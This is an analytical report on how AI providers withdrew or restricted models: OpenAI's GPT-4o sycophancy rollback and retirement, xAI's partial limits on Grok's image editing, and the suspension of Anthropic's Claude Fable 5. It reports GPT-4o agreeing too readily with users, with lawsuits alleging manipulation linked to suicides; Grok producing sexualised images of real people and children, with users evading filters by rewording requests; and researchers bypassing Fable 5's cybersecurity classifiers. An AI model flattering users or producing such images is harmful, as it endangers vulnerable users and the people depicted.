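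OpenAI could have shown a short notice in the app to everyone who used GPT-4o between 24 and 29 April. The notice could have given the dates, explained that the model had agreed with users too readily, and suggested a second opinion on any important decision. OpenAI would not have needed to search private conversations to do this. Most recipients would have received only trivial flattery from the model, and some would have worried unnecessarily, but that seems a small harm compared with leaving the others uninformed.

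### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. Many users had no time to prepare. One, who used the model in a creative business, called its loss "without prior notice" a "huge blow" in a post quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Others wrote that they had lost a friend.

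Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Altman restored the model as an option for paying users only. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In that explanation, OpenAI did not mention any safety test before the model returned. Wu notes that after bringing GPT-4o back, the company credited GPT-5 with reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with the older model. By its own account, OpenAI was still offering paying users a model that did worse in that respect.

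In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This was a partial withdrawal by topic, since GPT-4o stayed available for ordinary conversation while OpenAI moved some of the riskier exchanges to models it considered better suited to them. Many #keep4o users objected to this too.

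The final retirement was slower, and its date depended on how people reached the model.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, apart from custom chatbots on business and education plans |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes the programming-interface version that followed ChatGPT's GPT-4o |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception for custom chatbots ends |
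| 23 October 2026 | The oldest dated version leaves the programming interface |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o is due to leave the programming interface |

Ordinary subscribers had 15 days' notice. Customers on business and education plans could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Digital Matters reported the October 23 shutdown in *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) and the final shutdown on January 14 in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), published 12 weeks before that date. Software developers therefore had much longer to adapt than people who used the model for company. That is reasonable if removal only means rewriting code, but less so if it also causes distress.

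OpenAI kept users' old conversations but continued them with newer models. Just before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own replacements. Users could still reach GPT-4o through the programming interface, but the most recent fixed version there dated from November 2024 and lacked the later changes that ChatGPT users had become used to.

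### How many people the retirement affected

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be about 500,000 people if applied to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, but OpenAI did not give the number of daily users behind the percentage.

The figure also makes demand look lower than it was. Only paying subscribers could choose their model (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. A daily count also misses people who went back to GPT-4o once or twice a week. Even so, most subscribers had clearly moved to other models, and the share who preferred GPT-4o is a poor measure of how badly its loss affected them.

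### Research on distress after a removal

The broadest evidence comes from a study by Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Disrupted Companionship*. They collected 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of these cases, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between 90 days before the change and 14 days after it. They used software to estimate how many showed signs of anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other distress. They then compared the level after each change with the earlier trend, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant to account for wider shifts in mood.

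After an average change, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11.5%, though the plausible range included no rise. If 1% of posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.1%.

The type of change made a larger difference. Do and colleagues separated changes that removed something people relied on for the relationship from those that left it available. Relative to the earlier trend, the odds of suicidal language were about 46% higher after the first kind than after the second. They classed the April update as milder, because users still had GPT-4o, and the model's later removal as more serious. They also classed every restriction on what users could discuss as serious, even though the chatbot stayed online. Limiting a model to certain topics may therefore cause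 more distress than the small technical change would suggest.

Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, with the odds of lonely language about 49% higher than after changes with such help. Poor advance notice had no clear link with the immediate reaction, but signs of depression grew faster over the following two weeks when notice was poor. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because the researchers sorted notice into only two categories and counted about one week's warning as adequate in one case. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning reduced feelings of loss when an AI conversation ended, especially among more attached people.

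These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of a typical change. The study by Do and colleagues usually included a case only if users had visibly complained or the chatbot had disappeared completely. People who post in a forum about a companion app are also likely to be more attached to it than other users. The software measured the wording of posts rather than the health of the people who wrote them, so a complaint that OpenAI had "killed" a companion might have been rated as more suicidal than it was. Some forms of distress, such as stress and anxiety, faded over the two weeks after the change.

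Lai's study of 1,482 English posts, written by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025, helps explain what people missed about GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced on users, 52% demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The group of 31 is small, but the result is consistent with the protest being partly about having no choice.

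*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English posts from the first two days. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two cultures, and nearly all of it came from one social network, but it suggests that a provider should not judge the reaction from English posts alone. Naito recommends a short period in which the old and new models are both available.

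Wu's collection covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted them by content. Among posts with a specific demand, 42% were for keeping or restoring GPT-4o, 46% were for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and only about 1% were for compensation or a similar remedy. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so they represent a committed group of users. The sorting has also not been fully checked.

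Interviews suggest that the attachment was real for at least some people. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) drew on 41,867 Reddit entries, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, and found that people with AI companions considered changes by the company more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. But GPT-4o may not be the most extreme case. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison with Replika, a companion app. Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after its maker removed erotic roleplay in 2023 than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5.

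None of these studies followed the same people from before the removal to months afterwards. They give good reason to think some users were distressed, but they cannot show how many became ill or how many were better off without the model.

### Lawsuits over the model's effects

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others were suing over harm they blamed on it. Seven lawsuits were filed in California on 6 November 2025, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, from the Japanese incident record 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which draws on the Associated Press. The lawsuits concern six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

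The parents of a 16-year-old sued in August 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, alleging that OpenAI rushed the model to market and that ChatGPT failed to intervene over 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether the model contributed to each death. They mainly concern how OpenAI designed and released GPT-4o, so they do not directly address its decision to bring the model back. But the warmth that made users miss GPT-4o may also have made it dangerous for some of them. If the allegations are right, every extra month of service carried a risk that people campaigning to keep the model did not take into account.

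No study compares the two harms. The research on removal has counted distressed posts, while the lawsuits describe a few people in detail, and neither gives a rate of serious injury among GPT-4o's users. OpenAI may have better evidence in its own records, but its retirement announcement cited low usage and improvements in newer models and did not discuss safety.

### When to go back and when to keep a model available

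A provider that has kept an earlier version can go back to it before it understands what is wrong with the new one. OpenAI was able to remove the April update within days and leave ChatGPT running, whereas a company with only one version must choose between a hurried repair and a suspension. Staff can also compare the new version with the old one. A provider should keep the previous version ready to run and check beforehand that it still works with the rest of the product.

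Rolling back is safest when the older version has a good record. OpenAI called its earlier GPT-4o "more balanced", but staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. The rollback removed a sudden increase in sycophancy and may have left a lower level in place. A provider that rolls back should test the older version for the same fault, especially if its usual tests have just missed it.

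Removing a model is more likely to do harm when people have used it for a long time and cannot keep using it or prepare for its removal. Both were true of the August removal. The February removal came with two weeks' notice, but individual subscribers could not keep using the model in ChatGPT afterwards. When a model has no urgent fault, letting existing users choose between the old and new models for a few months would use some of the provider's computing power but could spare some users distress. If the model is seriously dangerous, the same delay exposes people to the danger, so it would be better to remove it quickly and offer support, such as exported conversations and details of crisis services.

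In October 2026, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Users could then run the model without depending on OpenAI, but OpenAI could not correct their copies, even if the lawsuits' claims about GPT-4o's effects proved true.

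## Grok: image editing restricted on some surfaces, January 2026

In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok, which was producing sexualised pictures of real people, including some who appeared to be children. The restriction applied only to some surfaces. xAI left image editing running on others, where journalists soon found that it still worked. This was a narrower response than OpenAI's rollback of April 2025, which replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users.

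xAI belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. A user could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result for anyone to see. Musk announced the editing feature on 24 December 2025. It worked without the permission or knowledge of whoever had posted the original picture, according to the timeline by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*. In the last days of December, requests to undress women and girls became a trend. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest in the feature exploded.

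### How many images Grok made

The New York Times published the more cautious of the two main estimates. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts on X. They counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which gives 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

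The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. The CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains most of the difference from the lower estimate.

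Neither figure is a count of victims. Space Daily noted that the CCDH did not say how many pictures lacked the subject's consent. Some users may have been editing photographs of themselves, and one person could appear in hundreds of images.

The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaling up from these gives about 23,000, but sampling error alone means the true figure could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. An earlier study for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December. Another result was that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. This figure is not comparable with the CCDH's count because it covers all images, sexualised or not, and Google's Gemini model judged the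 ages, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

The researcher Genevieve Oh used a third method, monitoring Grok for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, similar in scale to the daily averages of 200,000 in the New York Times estimate and 270,000 in the CCDH's. TechSpot (2026) reported that other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour combined. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, confirmed that people had used Grok to create criminal images of children aged 11 to 13.

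### Which surfaces X closed

On 9 January (Conger and colleagues date it to the 8th), Grok began answering public requests with a message that image generation and editing were limited to paying subscribers. The limit applied to public replies, but Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that non-subscribers could still edit pictures through X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the X app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for non-subscribers.

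On 14 January, X announced further restrictions in a statement reprinted in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026). The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Only subscribers could use the account to create or edit other images. In countries where images of real people in revealing clothing are illegal, X would also stop all users from generating them through the Grok account or "Grok in X", X's chat tab.

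| Surface | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, with revealing edits of real people blocked; bikini images became rare |
| Edit button on X's website | Free users could still edit | Free users could still edit on 15 January |
| Long press in the X app | Free users could still edit | Sexualised edits still possible in X's mobile apps in Britain |
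| Grok tab on X | Apparently no new limit | Blocked only in countries where the images are illegal; a later test found that it still undressed men |
| Separate Grok app and website | Free users could still edit | Free accounts still worked in Britain and the US |

The entries for mid-January come from journalists' own tests. Matthews (2026) found that free users could still use the edit button on the Thursday after the announcement, but that test covered editing in general, not undressing people. According to a second TechSpot article (2026), reporters at The Verge used free accounts in Britain to make sexualised edits of women, often just by rewording the request. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes tests that used free accounts on Grok's website to remove the clothes from pictures of two men. In Britain, the Grok app asked for a year of birth and then did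 the same.

Such tests prove that a route was open, but not how often it worked. According to WIRED, some users of a pornography forum still got results after several tries, while one complained that "literally nothing works anymore". X may have been tightening its filters while the journalists were testing them. But Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a Verge reporter later got Grok to undress pictures of him on the app, in the chat tab and on the website, where he did not need an account.

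### Public images fell, but private ones went uncounted

The restrictions worked fairly well on the public surface. *Grok Unleashed Updated* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that verified subscribers made 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. If subscribers made as many images as before, these two changes would have cut the number of revealing public images by about 96%.

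Most of the improvement in the images Grok would produce seems to have come with the later changes. Limiting requests to subscribers reduced the number of people who could ask, but a subscriber could still have Grok publicly post an image of a stranger edited to appear undressed. For non-subscribers, the limit mainly stopped Grok from posting the edited images. Ars Technica concluded that public posting was the only problem X had rushed to solve.

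Stopping publication still had some value. Tools for making such pictures existed before, but Grok put the results directly into a large social network, often in a thread where the person in the photograph and their friends would see them. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, a small number compared with what Grok posted in a single day. Users of the private surfaces had to save the picture and upload it by hand, which may have deterred people who were joining in with a joke, but not someone determined to humiliate a former partner.

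Closing public replies gave users a reason to move to the other surfaces, which were free and only a click or two away. The same company ran them all, so users did not have to find a new tool or learn new prompts. Forum posts show that some people were using the app and website for this purpose after the restrictions, though some had probably used them all along. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the app and website would produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit material than Grok produced on X, so users who moved could make worse images than before.

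Nobody outside xAI can say how much use moved, because researchers could count the images Grok posted publicly but not those it made in private. The 96% figure is therefore an upper estimate of the benefit, and any estimate of a partial restriction's effect has to account for use that moves elsewhere.

Users also changed what they asked for on the same surface. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. If a filter blocks one type of clothing, users can look for the next most revealing type. Blocking all edits to a real person's clothes would be harder to get around, but it would also mean refusing someone who wants to try on a winter coat.

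xAI had made the filter's job harder by allowing some nudity on purpose. It had added a "spicy mode" for sexual images and video in August 2025, and Musk said that Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". Google and OpenAI do not directly permit nude images, so their filters can refuse them without first asking who is in the picture. Grok's had to tell a real person from an invented one. For edits this should have been manageable, since an uploaded photograph is a strong clue that the person exists.

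X could instead have withdrawn the editing feature, launched on 24 December, until it had a working filter. The feature was about two weeks old when the restrictions began, so few people or products can have depended on it. Removing it would have ended editing through public replies, the edit button and the long press together, though xAI would have had to decide separately about the app and website. Harrison Dupré argues that a normal company would have disconnected the chatbot from the platform. X had strong commercial reasons to keep it. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

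### Payment as a way to identify users

X justified the subscriber limit by saying it would help ensure that people who used the Grok account to break the law or X's rules "can be held accountable". Subscribers have given X a name and card details, so X or the police could trace an illegal picture to a person. Musk had already warned on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

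The argument has some force for images of children, which are criminal in many countries and investigated by police. It is much weaker for pictures of adults, because punishment comes after the picture has spread and usually depends on the victim finding it and complaining. According to Harrison Dupré, xAI countersued one woman who had sued it on 15 January over deepfakes of her, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. The threat of being identified also does little to deter someone who can use a website without an account.

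Musk blamed the problem partly on users' requests and on "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, without getting around any safeguards. If ordinary requests produce the harm, identifying the people who make them is a poor substitute for refusing the requests.

The British government called the subscriber limit "insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence" and said it turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Nolan (2026) reported similar criticism from lawmakers and victims. Burgess, in *X didn’t fix Grok’s ‘undressing’ problem*, reports that the message turning free users away included a link to a subscription costing $395 a year, so X had invited the criticism. A provider that limits a dangerous function to known customers can at least avoid advertising it to everyone it refuses.

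### Limits by country

The block applies only in countries where the images are illegal, so the extent of this partial withdrawal depends on local law rather than on the harm the images cause. The British online safety charity SWGfL objected to this in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, and complained that protection was again arriving after the abuse. Such a block normally depends on the user's location, so it would not protect a woman in London from someone who edits her photograph in a country without such a law.

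British law encourages blocking by country. When Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened its investigation, it pointed out that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. X applied the block in Britain by 15 January. Sharing such images was already an offence there, but creating them did not become one until 6 February.

Indonesia blocked Grok entirely on Saturday 10 January, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed on Sunday, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The blocks covered every surface and also removed Grok's harmless functions for people there. The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026) describes both blocks as temporary, but Kapoor does not report what xAI had to do to have them lifted. Unless a government publishes its conditions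 for lifting a block, a company cannot tell whether a filter on X would be enough or whether the app and website must meet the same standard.

Three Democratic U.S. senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their app stores. Removal would have made the apps harder to get, but people could still have used the websites.

### The investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the 9th to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X limited public replies to subscribers around the same day. Ofcom's deadline may have contributed, though several governments were also making threats. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site.

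Ofcom's powers over Grok depend on the surface. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, including pictures posted on X. It generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Pornographic pictures are an exception, and a service that generates them must check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) therefore announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The regulator had least power over the surfaces that xAI left most open in January. On the same day as Ofcom's announcement, the Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into X and xAI. It enforces data protection law, which does not depend on whether anyone shares the picture.

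Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). This is much closer to an effectiveness check than relying on X's account of its filters. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and issued no provisional finding. It had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X, which X corrected at once. This fault was not directly related to the January reports about Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok continued to produce sexualised images after users said the subjects had not consented.

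The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding functions that critically affect those risks, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Brussels Signal reported in *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) that X must keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026.

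The case still had no outcome on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Act mentioned Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate service.

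An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best way forward when the Commission has not yet enforced the existing ones. The ban may still help with the app and website, because it applies to the AI tool, while the Digital Services Act applies to the platform that spreads the pictures.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law. In June, months after xAI's promises, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users had often got past the filters by indirectly describing what they wanted.

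### What users and victims were told

xAI had restricted Grok on X before. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company restricted its text replies. That was a better match between restriction and harm. The offensive messages reached the public through Grok's own account, so stopping the replies stopped most of the damage. An edited photograph can harm the person in it whichever surface produced it.

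The first acknowledgement in January came from the chatbot. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its maker knows or plans, and image editing stayed open to everyone for most of another week. Free users learned of the subscriber limit only when Grok refused a request. The statement of 14 January explained the new rules much more clearly but, as Matthews pointed out, did not mention the separate Grok website. In Britain, users who asked for a blocked picture got a one-line refusal.

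All these messages addressed people who wanted to make images. The people in the photographs needed a notice more, because they could report an image, ask for its removal or go to the police only if they knew it existed. When a request to Grok was a reply to someone's post, X had a record of who had posted it and could have sent that person a link to remove the resulting image.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. If the same share held for the estimated 23,000 such images overall, more than 6,000 would still have been online a day after X announced that it had fixed the Grok account.

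## Claude Fable 5: suspended for everyone, then restored, June and July 2026

xAI kept Grok's image editing running on several surfaces while governments pressed it to stop. Five months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended two models on every surface, even for Americans whom the US government had not told it to cut off. The public model, Claude Fable 5, had been available for three days and stayed off for nearly 19.

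Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software, could use it. Fable 5 was open to the public but came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

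### From release to shutdown and back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials what its researchers found |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export-control order from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department approves Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations |
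| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own surfaces, with cloud resellers to follow |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. Amazon's researchers first told Anthropic about the problem, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies called officials before the shutdown, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

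The two sides give different accounts of the day of the order, a Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were requests and the afternoon call was the first ultimatum.

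The Commerce Department then sent an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect at once and require no public consultation. The department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The shutdown came about a day after Amazon warned officials.

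### Why everyone lost access

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

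X could block some Grok images by country because that requires only a user's approximate location. To keep Fable 5 running for anyone under the order, Anthropic had to know both where the person was and whether they were a US citizen or lawful resident. A Canadian working in Boston counted as a foreign national, and an American in Paris was outside the country. The legal definition of a foreign person in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* excludes US citizens and lawful residents.

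Indirect use made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to customers, warns that a foreign employee or contractor could reach the models through an internal tool, an automated agent or a system that routes requests. A narrower suspension would have needed roughly these records:

| Route to the model | Records needed |
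|---|---|
| Personal account | Proof of citizenship or residence, and current location |
| Business account | The same for every employee and contractor with access, and where the business is incorporated |
| Programming interface | The same for the people using the customer's product, whom only the deployer may know |
| Automated agent | The person on whose behalf the agent makes each request |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller's own records of its customers and their users |

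A card number or billing address would not have established a user's nationality, because a foreign national can have an American bank account. Anthropic could have collected passports in advance, but asking everyone for one would attract thieves and exclude people without one. Those seem like serious drawbacks to accept in order to comply more narrowly with a kind of order that no AI provider had ever received.

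A narrower suspension was more realistic for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations had access. About 200 firms were using Mythos models through Glasswing in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic could have asked American firms to certify that only citizens and lawful residents would use the model, but it would have had to collect and trust those promises in one evening, under threat of civil and criminal penalties.

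The department's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This solved the problem because nobody then had to check each user's nationality. If the first order had included a list of exempt organisations, some might never have lost access.

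Another option was to restrict Fable 5 by function. Anthropic already sent some blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request there while it investigated, and let people keep using Fable 5 for other work. This would have matched the danger more closely than a restriction by nationality, since an American can also misuse the model. But the order covered all uses of both models, so Anthropic would have had to offer the narrower restriction earlier that day, before the order arrived. It is not known whether officials would have accepted it.

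### A public statement, an error message and no warning

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. In it, the company named the two models, confirmed that the others would keep working, and apologised to customers. Simon Willison had read the statement by 9:01 p.m. and still had access to Fable 5. He then ran a program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. His log shows a last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59 (Willison, 2026).

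He received an error message saying that Fable 5 was unavailable, with advice to use Opus 4.8 and a link to the statement. This was a good notice for a developer, who could see as soon as the problem occurred what to use instead and where to find the reason. It was less useful for unattended software. A program that requested Fable 5 by name would keep failing until somebody changed the name or an automatic fallback took over, and its users might see only a broken feature.

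Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their promises to clients, data-handling limits and industry rules before sending work to a substitute model. A hospital or bank may have tested only one model for a task, so naming a fallback model helps most when the customer has already tested it.

People outside the talks had no warning except in the short interval between the statement and the shutdown. Anthropic could have warned customers that afternoon of a possible suspension, which would have let some of them save work or switch models. After 5:21 p.m., announcing a grace period would have meant openly providing access that the order had just forbidden.

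Most of the statement defended Fable 5's safeguards and objected to the order. The FDA advises against such distractions in a recall letter, but here they probably did little harm, since users had no faulty answers to recheck and the error message gave only the practical facts.

Claude also needed to be told about the suspension and restoration, because they happened after its training and it could have denied them when a user asked. A text that Willison (2026) posted in August gives the dates of the suspension and instructs Claude to confirm it accurately. Other providers could easily do the same, and have reason to, because many people will ask a chatbot about its own outage.

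### What customers lost

On 23 June, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could not recover ground lost to competitors during the suspension, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

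Legion asked the court to cancel the order and did not sue Anthropic. The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored the access at issue. Legion's claim of existential harm is hard to judge. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8, but it said Fable 5 was already central to its development work. Some customers may have come to depend on the model without choosing to, because their software automatically adopts the latest version.

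Users abroad lost access too. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). He did not describe any harm to patients. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when it lost access (The Next Web, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The suspension therefore interrupted some independent testing that could have helped show whether the safeguards were adequate.

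The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controls on foreign staff could exclude researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. They were exempted two weeks later.

People who defend software also lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model. That figure shows what such a model can contribute, but it doesn't measure what defenders lost in two or three weeks without it. Nobody has published an estimate of the total losses, and Anthropic did not mention refunds in its statement or when it restored the service.

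### The terms of return

The models returned in stages, starting with the one that had fewer safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department first cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed suspended because anyone could have used it. At this stage, the department relied more on who the users were than on how safe the model was.

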